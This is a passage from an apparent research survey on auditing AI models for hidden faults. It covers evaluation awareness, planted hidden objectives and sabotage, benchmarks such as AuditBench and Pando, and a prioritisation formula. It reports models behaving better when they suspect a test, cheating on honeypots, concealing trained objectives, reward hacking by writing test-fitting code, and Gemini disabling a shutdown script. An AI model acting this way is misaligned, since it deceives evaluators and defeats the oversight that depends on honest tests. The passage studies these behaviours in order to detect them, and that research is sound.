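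### Explaining what an agent may not try

Since unsafe exploration may involve no learned fault, researchers have instead tried to explain the safeguards around the agent.

One such safeguard is a shield, a program that blocks actions it calculates to be too risky, either during training or afterwards. It needs a model of the environment and a formal statement of what must not happen. The risk of taking action *a* in state *s*, looking *n* steps ahead, is

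risk(*s*, *a*, *n*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × risk(*s*′, *n* − 1)

The sum is over every state *s*′ that could come next, *P* is the probability of reaching it, and risk(*s*′, *n* − 1) is the risk from *s*′ if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold. If no action qualifies, it permits only the least risky one.

A shield is often a huge lookup table, which is about as hard to understand as a neural network. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) turn the table into a series of small decision trees. Suppose a shield stops a car from keeping its speed when there is an obstacle 4 metres ahead. One tree shows that the situation is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. Another shows that the car must brake because the distance is under 5 metres. A third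 shows that if the car kept its speed, it would be 2 metres from the obstacle after one step, and even braking wouldn't prevent a collision.

Rieder and colleagues tested this on a slippery grid with holes, a simulated motorway and an aircraft taxiing along a centre line. The largest motorway shield had 232,216 entries, and a single ordinary decision tree for the same shield had 555 nodes. The tree that classified situations had 57 nodes, and the trees that explained the permitted actions averaged 45. Most of the reduction therefore came from using a tree at all.

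The researchers used tree size to measure how understandable the explanations are, and left a user study to future work. The trees explain only the shield's decisions, not what the agent was trying to do or whether the environment model is right. If the model for a cleaning robot left out electrical outlets, the shield would permit the wet mop, and the trees would correctly explain that the action was safe according to the model. A person reading the trees might notice that outlets were missing, which is perhaps the best reason to have the explanations.

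There is a user study of a related method, but its results are weak. Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, summarise a trained agent's behaviour as a graph of situations and actions, with estimates of future reward and risk. They asked 270 people to predict and explain the behaviour of simulated agents that were under attack, with and without a safety mechanism:

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
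|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues take this as confirmation that combining the explanations works best. But adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unprotected agents, where understanding the danger matters most. For the protected agents, the gain was about ten more correct answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The graphs also weren't very accurate. Their predicted action matched the agent's real action 63% of the time under normal conditions, 43% under attack, and only 32% to 34% for agents with a safety mechanism.

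These agents had also finished training, so the study concerns risky behaviour in general, not exploration. Neither paper tested whether explanations help anyone prevent an accident while an agent is learning. For now, the main argument for using interpretability to address unsafe exploration is that people should be able to check their safeguards.

### When the model notices the test

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, which the coin agent could not do. This creates a distribution shift that the model itself can detect. The same test results fit both a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it is being tested, just as the same training rewards fit both an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level.

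Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalized if the model mentions it in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalized if only white-box methods reveal it. Anthropic measured both in Claude Mythos Preview, using automated audits in which another language model puts the model under study in difficult situations. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing or monitoring. They then ran an activation verbalizer on the activations at the marker that opens each of the model's turns, and had a language model check the resulting descriptions for signs that Mythos Preview thought it was being tested.

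The model showed no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns and ambiguous signs in 9.4%. It showed awareness in the remaining 7.6%, mostly without mentioning it. Awareness was especially common in scenarios about shutting the model down, giving it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high, or letting it discover something unethical during a routine task.

Counting turns understates the problem, because a model that recognises a test in one turn may remember it in later ones. Anthropic also counted separate conversations within the audits and found unverbalized awareness in 28.7% of them.

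For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions at Anthropic. Only seven turns (roughly 0.3%) showed awareness of being tested, and the model never mentioned it. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't produce talk of tests everywhere. But a chatbot selling uranium on the dark web looks much more like a test than a routine coding session does, so the verbalizer's output may reflect the scenario rather than the model's thoughts, as with the thoughts about a grader. Real conversations with equally high stakes would be a better control, and Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in them.

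A second method, a probe, gave only weak support. The researchers built it from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without statements such as "this is a test". Its results were noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's, possibly because the probe learned to detect explicit mentions of tests rather than whether the model treats the situation as a test.

Anthropic is more confident about cases that both methods flagged. It gives four examples in which the verbalizer's output indicated a test and the probe's reading was in the top 5%. In one, a user's questions to a credit union's assistant hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model wrote about a person in distress and offered crisis resources, while the verbalizer's output described an AI safety test.

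Some agreement of this kind would occur by chance. If the verbalizer flagged about 760 of 10,000 turns and the probe's readings were completely unrelated, about 38 of the flagged turns would still be in the probe's top 5%. The examples illustrate what unverbalized awareness might look like, but the weak correlation is better evidence of how far to trust the two methods, and it suggests caution.

### Suppressing the awareness

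A model's ability to recognise a test matters mainly if it changes what the model does. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that provoked a lot of unverbalized awareness of being tested and the others. But the scenarios differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether awareness affects behaviour.

Steering is a more direct test, and Anthropic had already used it for this purpose in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. For Mythos Preview, the researchers made three vectors from pairs of prompts. One represented recognising a test, another monitored outputs, and the third behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from an early version of the model at every layer while repeating the audits. The vectors about trains again served as controls.

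With awareness suppressed, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Cooperation with people trying to misuse it increased the most. Following harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased by less, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

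The pattern fits two explanations. The natural one is that Mythos Preview behaves somewhat better when it suspects a test. The other is that the prompts for recognising a test partly represent a more general suspicion that something is wrong with a request. Suppressing that suspicion would make the model easier to fool, so it would help with misuse more often even if being watched didn't affect its behaviour. A model that was hiding bad intentions would more likely have shown an increase in deception or power-seeking, and there was little sign of that.

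The experiment doesn't show how Mythos Preview would behave if it were certain that a situation was real. The steering reduced verbalized awareness but didn't eliminate it, and the researchers kept the steering weak because stronger steering produced strange outputs. The final model could also differ from the early version.

The size and direction of the effect also vary between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes a similar method for open-weight models, which uses linear probes to find activations related to test awareness and steering to strengthen or weaken them. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a summary of the same work, reports that awareness significantly affected safety behaviour, but in different ways across models. A developer can't assume that a model which recognises a test will behave well. In tests by the safety organisation Apollo, described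 in *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark called some scenarios "classic alignment honeypots" and took covert actions anyway.

### Awareness in later models

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that recent models could easily distinguish many of its evaluations from at least some kinds of real use. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, due to be dispensed automatically with no pharmacist on duty. It wrote that this was a "classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and decided to alert someone but not cancel the prescription. That decision may have been sensible, but it doesn't show what the model would do in a real pharmacy.

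The measured rates have risen since then. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects figures from Anthropic's newer method, in which an investigator with white-box tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of at least 6 means that the evidence connects awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made:

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher |
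|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures aren't comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which was a share of turns and didn't require any connection to a choice. They also depend on a judge's opinion about that connection, which nobody intervened to check. cheema's main complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of in which direction, or by how much, awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is reasonable, because a model that recognises 43% of tests and behaves the same regardless is much less worrying than one that recognises 10% and behaves well only in those.

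In a simple black-box experiment, peralice took a honeypot, a task designed to tempt models into cheating, and added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to the start of the prompt. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards) from 34% to 7% of runs. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

Telling a model about a test is different from letting it notice one, and Fable 5.2 may have taken the line as a hint not to cheat. But other results also suggest that its good scores depend on recognising honeypots. It almost never cheated in most of peralice's environments, and its cheating rate averaged about 10% over the whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it still cheated on the software task with known flaws, which wasn't designed as a honeypot. A developer who relied only on the honeypots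 could easily conclude that reward hacking was nearly solved.

Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to catch changes in its goals or behaviour. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treated this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. White-box measurements are therefore useful despite their noise, especially when researchers combine them with steering to test the effect on behaviour.

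Removing evaluation awareness through training looks difficult. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a short training run in which awareness increased even though researchers had filtered out the examples that showed it.

Another approach is to test models on real situations, as Anthropic did when it rewound real coding sessions to study destructive actions. Such sessions give a model much less reason to suspect a test. But a developer can only rewind a session that has already happened. Anthropic says it needs artificial evaluations for situations that haven't occurred yet, and those are where a misgeneralised goal would be hardest to anticipate.

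## Comparing methods on models with planted failures

Most of the studies so far tested one or two methods on a model and task the researchers chose, so it's hard to tell whether a different method would have found the same failure more easily. To compare methods directly, researchers train or code a fault into a model, run several methods on it, and check the results against what they planted.

### What makes a comparison fair

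Many claims about a model's internals, including those an activation verbalizer produces, are impossible to check unless someone already knows the model's fault. If researchers trained a model to please graders, they at least know what a method should find.

The methods also need equal access and an equal budget, since an auditor who can query a model a thousand times will probably find more than one who can query it ten times. At least one auditor should have no interpretability tools, because some models' faults can be found just by questioning them. A white-box tool can therefore appear to work when questioning the model would have been enough, a problem that Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call the elicitation confounder in *Pando*.

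The comparison should include some models with no planted fault, to check for false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. But the saboteurs hadn't learned to hide what they were doing, and two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

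The early benchmark *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) had a baseline without explanations but no planted faults. Two small language models answered yes/no questions on 12 topics, including sycophancy and power-seeking. GPT-4 then predicted the models' answers to new questions after seeing ten similar ones, with or without explanations. The explanations came from integrated gradients, attention patterns, contrasting examples and the models' own accounts of their reasoning.

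None of the four methods reliably reduced prediction error. For one model, the average error (where 0 is perfect) was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 to 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and 0.08 to 0.10 with them. On sycophancy, contrasting examples cut the error for one of the models from 0.19 to 0.15, but a simple regression on the wording of the questions reached 0.14 without any explanations.

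Tests of SAEs in 2025 were also disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared probes trained on SAE features with simpler classifiers across 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage for SAEs. SAEs might still be more useful in an audit where nobody knows what to look for.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an audit of this kind, which they called an auditing game. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

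The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared. These ranged from harmless ones, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. It also acted on preferences left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

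Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and found the objective using SAEs, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only query the model, and failed. Because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, the game can't show how much examining the model's internals helped. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data.

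*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the teams with language-model agents, because people can't play the game again once they know the answer. A single agent won 13% of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings won 42% of the time. The tools were the same, so extra effort alone more than tripled the success rate, which is a good reason to compare methods on equal budgets.

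Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents could win with an SAE trained on the documents about the invented study and failed with one trained on other text. They suspect that the successful SAE was partly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

### The same game with a verbalizer

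Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could win without seeing any of the training data. They trained an activation verbalizer and an SAE on generic text, then gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 various combinations of tools. The agent won if its report established that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

The agent won 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the verbalizer on the response, and found text describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

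The verbalizer also helped agents that could search all the training data. Agents that could search only the early documents usually found the invented study almost immediately, and the verbalizer gave them no further benefit. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents discovered, so it mainly explained the habits they had already seen.

This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a motive in an audit, but there are several reasons for caution:

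- The agent still failed at least 85% of the time.
- The researchers trained the verbalizer on the layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. A verbalizer trained on a later layer named specific biases but never the general idea. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.
- They changed the grading rules from the earlier study to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. That seems fair, but it benefits tools that produce such evidence.
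- The verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the invented study.

The last point may be another case of the elicitation confounder. The target had learned not to confess in conversation, but the verbalizer was a copy with a different task, and it may have revealed its own knowledge without reading much from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the result as eliciting the model's latent knowledge, which could mean knowledge read from the activations or knowledge the verbalizer already had. The difference might not matter to an auditor, who learns the secret either way. To tell which it was, researchers could run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku 3.5. If it still talked about reward-model bias, it would be reporting its own knowledge.

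### Many hidden behaviours

A test that uses one model with one objective is narrow. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include deferring to users who are wrong, writing code that only returns the answers needed to pass its tests, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

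Each behaviour has four model versions. Two learned it from sample conversations and two from documents describing it. Both models in each pair were then trained on example answers that didn't confess to the behaviour, and one was also penalised for confessing.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any was right. The researchers ran each combination of tool and target 16 times.

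Three of the tools prompt the target in unusual ways. Prefilling supplies the first words of the target's answer. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message. Text completion makes it continue text outside the chat format. In the "scaffolded" version of each tool, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
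|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the white-box tools did as well as the scaffolded black-box ones. On the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained on conversations. On the models penalised for confessing, they lowered the success rate by an average of 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

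These averages make white-box tools look worse than most of them were. One of the five, steering towards honesty, lowered success by 11 points on the easiest targets, so the other four must have raised it by about 11 points on average. If honesty steering lowered success by a similar amount on the harder targets, it would account for most of the losses there.

The budgets weren't equal either. Tool outputs didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens, so the scaffolded tools provided many extra queries, while the SAE covered a fixed set of 50 generic prompts. The success rates also include no penalty for false alarms, because every target had a hidden behaviour and the agent had ten guesses.

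In the comments on a LessWrong post about *AuditBench*, one reader was surprised that training models to resist questioning weakened white-box tools as much as black-box ones. Many people would have expected white-box tools to have an advantage on such models. The reader called the result "a meaningful negative update" on this kind of interpretability for auditing. Another commenter replied that it counts mostly against current methods, since much better ones could exist. Part of the explanation may be that the agent has to confirm a tool's hints by talking to the target, so every tool is less useful when the target reveals little.

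### Good evidence that doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by checking whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never called the text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's responses, it often supplied words that the target would probably have produced anyway.

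Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. Petri, an automated auditor, had already held conversations with each target, and agents that read summaries of those conversations asked the target only about a third as many questions of their own.

An agent could also have the right evidence and miss its meaning. For the model that writes code to fit its tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent responded with generic coding questions and never checked whether the target was copying expected answers. An experienced engineer might have recognized what those features suggested, so a tool's poor score may be partly due to the agent using it.

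### Hidden rules on an equal budget

Pando comes closest to a fair comparison. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes/no decisions from ten labelled fields. For example, a copy might decide whether to buy a car based on its colour, year, horsepower and other fields. Each copy followed a secret rule that used one to four of the fields.

A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, and a third learned to give a convincing explanation that cited the wrong fields. The rest learned only to make decisions. This let the researchers control how much someone could discover by asking the model.

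Every method got the same ten decisions from a model, plus the output of one tool run on those ten cases. GPT-5.1 used this information to guess the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to new cases. These are the percentages of new decisions it predicted correctly:

| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
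| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching refines gradient attribution. The logit lens turns a middle layer's activations directly into predicted words. Circuit tracing estimates which internal features influenced one another as the model produced its output.

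When the model's explanations were truthful, asking it worked best. Otherwise, only the two gradient methods helped, and only slightly. They were more useful for identifying which fields the rule used. Without explanations, relevance patching raised the score for identifying those fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. It also helped more when there was less other evidence, improving predictions by about 10 points when the auditor saw only three decisions.

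No method was much use for the hardest rules. With four fields, accuracy was between 57% and 61%, while always guessing a model's more common answer could be correct up to 60% of the time.

To find out why the other tools failed, Zhong and colleagues checked what the tools' scores depended on. Whether a field was in the rule explained 55.5% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but only 2.3% for the logit lens. Which field it was explained 46.8% of the variation for the logit lens. The logit lens could therefore show that the model encoded a car's colour, but not that the decision depended on it.

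The gradient results look less impressive beside a baseline program that had no access to internals and searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, nearly matching relevance patching when explanations were misleading. The program had an advantage because it was given the form of the rules. But its score suggests that gradients partly made up for GPT-5.1's failure to make full use of the examples.

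Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a white-box tool can help. If *D* is the set of observed decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it, then

0 ≤ Acc(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

Acc is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with that information, and *I* measures how much information the tool adds about the decision beyond what is already available. If it adds none, the gain is zero. The upper limit is generous because it allows a gain of 5 points from only 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats of information, and a yes/no answer can hold up to 0.69 nats.

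The left side of the inequality means that an ideal auditor never does worse with an extra tool, because it can ignore the tool's output. The agents in AuditBench often did worse, so at least some of their failures came from how they used the tools.

### Why the results differ

The three sets of results agree that SAEs added little or nothing, except on a few individual behaviours. They disagree mainly about the verbalizer, which neither AuditBench nor Pando tested. The closest tool in AuditBench was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It was one of the two best white-box tools in AuditBench.

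The tasks also differed. Pando's auditor had to find which inputs a decision depended on, which is what gradient attribution is designed to estimate. AuditBench's agent had to name a behaviour, and it could often do so by provoking that behaviour. In the auditing game, the behaviours were easy to see, but the motive that connected them was hard to find. A tool that describes activations in sentences is well suited to naming a motive, but it did no better than the alternatives at finding more behaviours.

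The comparisons also differ in how strong their black-box methods were. Those compared with the verbalizer succeeded less than 3% of the time, but they included nothing like AuditBench's scaffolded tools. It would be useful to test scaffolded text completion by giving it to an agent in the auditing game. It might work well there because the target model had learned from documents, and the tool found the hidden behaviour in over 80% of audits of AuditBench models that had also learned from documents.

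None of the budgets include the resources needed to build the tools. For a 27-billion-parameter open model, the main stage of training a verbalizer took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, while a gradient calculation needs no training.

### Results by type of failure

These benchmarks rank tools mostly by their average success, but an average over very different failures isn't much help to someone worried about one of them. Some of the papers do give results for individual behaviours:

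| Planted failure | Best reported result without internals | Best reported result with internals |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that depend on particular inputs, with misleading explanations | 78.5% of decisions predicted | 78.7%, with relevance patching |
| Opposing AI regulation when discussing specific laws | 15 of 16 audits | 14 of 16, with activation oracles |
| Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers | 15 of 16 audits | No white-box tool helped |

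Pando supports matching feature attribution to reliance on a proxy, and its result is more encouraging than those for hospital tags on X-rays. But Pando's inputs come in ten labelled fields, so an auditor who knows which part of the input the model used also knows which property it used. An auditor can't infer the property this way when the input is a flattering sentence or a photograph.

The methods gave mixed results on reward hacking. The verbalizer helped reveal a general aim of pleasing reward models, but the SAE's evidence about copied test answers did not help. Deferring to users, a habit that flawed reward models can encourage, was easier to find by reading Petri's longer conversations. Agents given these conversations identified it in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for agents that only chatted.

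The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers is more like the coin-seeking agent, because it behaves normally until a particular situation arises. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracle all read activations from generic prompts, which presumably didn't mention Anthropic, so there was probably no signature of the flattery to find. User sampling worked because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the situation that triggers the flattery. A white-box tool might have done better on those messages, but the auditor would have had little need for it after reading them.

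None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is a side effect, meaning damage to something outside the task. There is some older evidence on agents that lack information about their surroundings. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a Space Invaders agent that couldn't see the position of its own ship. Non-experts identified the flaw 57% of the time at first, and 90% after seeing how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently.

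### Scoring an explanation by the repair

Rachum and colleagues propose EvalXRL, a benchmark for testing whether an explanation helps someone fix a broken agent. A coding agent would receive a faulty reinforcement-learning agent and one explanation method, which it could use repeatedly to test its ideas. A separate program would then score the repaired agent's performance from 0 to 1.

Several of the proposed faults involve reward hacking. One agent controls traffic lights and switches them back and forth, which raises the number of cars passing per second but makes the queues longer. Another keeps changing a data centre's cooling settings to reduce its energy use at each instant, violating temperature limits over longer periods. Other faults involve distribution shift. A cooling agent trained on summer weather has to work in winter, and a traffic controller trained at quiet times has to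 handle rush hour.

Each method's score would appear alongside the scores for a coding agent with no explanation method and a coding agent told what the fault was. Suppose the repaired agent scores 0.6 without explanations, 0.7 with them, and 0.9 when the coding agent knows the fault. The explanations would then provide a third of the possible benefit. If the score without explanations were already 0.88, the test could hardly distinguish a good method from a useless one.

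That could easily happen, because the coding agent can read the source code and retrain the faulty agent. One planned fault makes an agent short-sighted by changing a single number from 0.99 to 0.3, and a good programmer might spot that without any explanation. The distribution-shift faults have no bug in the code, but a coding agent might fix them just by retraining on more varied weather or traffic. For reward hacking, the benchmark also has to score repairs with something other than the flawed reward, or an agent that kept hacking could look repaired. The design allows for a separate scoring function.

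The August 2026 paper describes the benchmark's design and hypotheses but has no results, and it leaves a pilot run to a follow-up paper. If the benchmark works, it will test whether an auditor knows how to fix a fault. The other benchmarks don't test this, and an auditor can name a fault correctly without knowing how to fix it.

### How realistic are planted faults?

A planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more spread out. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than those that learned it from conversations.

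This matters a lot for the verbalizer's success in the auditing game. The target had been trained on documents that described its habits as reward-model biases, so it already had a concept that the verbalizer could name. Real models may have no such concept. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. A model trained on its scores could pick up these habits without learning that they are reward-model biases.

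Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The targets in the auditing game and AuditBench were trained to resist questioning, while a model that has naturally learned to add extra spaces has had no such training. How hard planted faults are to find depends heavily on the details of this training. In the original auditing game, when researchers had the model continue a third-person description of its own strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025) planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, and the rate was close to zero.

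The replication also found an SAE feature that was active when the model exploited various biases and when it processed the documents about them. The SAE came from the ordinary Llama model, so its training hadn't included those documents. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers weren't sure that noticing the feature would have helped an auditor.

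Researchers can make planted faults more realistic by letting them develop as they might in practice. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that if a test model acquires its fault in roughly the same way as a real model, its internal representations should roughly match the real model's. The version of GPT-OSS-20B that learned to hack during reinforcement learning is a good example, because the researchers planted only the loopholes.

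Another option is to use natural faults whose causes developers have since confirmed. For example, auditors who haven't been told the cause could use different tools and equal budgets to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Such faults are clearly realistic, but only the developer can supply the models, and the faults it has already explained may be easier to diagnose than those it hasn't.

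## Using the matches to set research priorities

When a tool finds a planted fault that ordinary questioning misses, researchers learn that it can help with faults of that kind. Whether they should spend the next year improving the tool also depends on how much damage such faults do, whether anyone can fix them, and what else the researchers could do with the year.

The argument for choosing research by matching methods to failures has four premises:

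1. Some failures do more harm in total than others, because they happen more often or because each case is worse.
2. For some of these failures, an interpretability method catches cases that the best behavioural test misses.
3. Catching the extra cases leads to a fix.
4. More research would increase the number of extra cases caught.

The first three premises suggest a formula for what a method is worth against a given failure:

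value = frequency × harm per case × added detection × chance of a fix

Added detection is the share of cases that developers catch with the method minus the share they catch without it, at the same false-alarm rate. A fix is anything that prevents the harm, including withdrawing the model. The value is zero if any factor is zero.

### A worked case

The numbers here are invented. Suppose reward hacking is ten times as frequent as a hidden goal, and the chance of a fix is the same for both, so we can leave that chance out.

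| | Reward hacking | Hidden goal, equal harm | Hidden goal, five times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm per case | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Detection without interpretability | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection with interpretability | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Added detection | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Value | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If a case of each failure does equal harm, reward hacking ranks first, even though interpretability improves its detection by much less than it does for the hidden goal. The hidden goal ranks first once a case of it is more than 2.5 times as harmful as a case of reward hacking. People who worry about hidden goals often think they could be hundreds of times worse than a faked test result, while others doubt they will do much harm. No interpretability experiment can settle that disagreement, and it could easily affect the ranking more than anything in the previous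 sections.

The ranking also depends on the chance of a fix. If developers can fix 80% of the reward hacks they catch but only 20% of the hidden goals, the values at five times the harm are 0.4 for reward hacking and 0.2 for hidden goals, so reward hacking ranks first again.

The 20 points of added detection for the hidden goal may also be too high, since the verbalizer's gain in the auditing game was closer to 10 points. With 10 points, a hidden goal five times as harmful as reward hacking would only tie with it in priority.

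The formula gives a method's current value, but the fourth premise is about how much further research would add. Suppose another year of work would raise detection of reward hacking from 95% to 96% and detection of the hidden goal from 30% to 40%. If both failures are equally harmful, each improvement is worth 0.1, so the two projects are equally valuable even though the existing method is worth more against reward hacking.

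### Repeated failures and diagnosis

The formula overvalues detection of recurring failures, because a developer gets many chances to notice them. Suppose all ten reward hacks come from one flawed training task, and the developer repairs it after catching any of them. If each hack has an independent 90% chance of being caught, an average of about 0.11 hacks go undetected before the first catch. At 95%, the average is about 0.05. The gain is therefore about 0.06 hacks instead of 0.5, and the hidden goal ranks first even at equal harm.

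This depends heavily on the misses being independent. If the missed 10% are all of a kind the tests never detect, repeating the tests doesn't help, and the gain could be the full 0.5.

The formula also gives no credit to a method that helps developers fix failures they had already caught. Suppose they catch 90% of reward hacks with or without interpretability, but learning the cause raises the chance of a fix from 50% to 70%. That is worth 10 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.8, more than anything in the table, although the added detection is zero. A better formula is

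value = frequency × harm per case × (*D*₁*F*₁ − *D*₀*F*₀)

where *D* is the detection rate, *F* is the chance of a fix after detection, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the method.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team emphasizes diagnosis. If a model introduces a security flaw into the code that monitors it, the right response depends on whether the model was scheming or confused. The team argues that interpretability can help decide this by aiming for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators would gather evidence about one action and would not have to prove that the whole model is safe.

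In an early attempt, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut down its computer before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. They made this useful diagnosis without looking at any activations. *F*₀ in the formula should therefore be the chance of a fix after someone has read the transcript and tried a few different prompts.

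### Problems that ordinary training can't solve

Some interpretability researchers think ordinary machine learning should handle any failure that testers can easily provoke and recognise. If a chatbot flatters its users, a developer can collect examples, score them and train the chatbot to stop, and a steering vector is unlikely to work better. On this view, interpretability should target problems where this approach fails.

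Sometimes nobody can judge a model's behaviour. A coding agent, for example, may know that its program contains a hack too subtle for reviewers to spot. A lie detector that worked on the statement "this code contains no reward hacks" would then be very valuable, but it would be hard to check, because the model might appear to confess to a hack it hadn't written.

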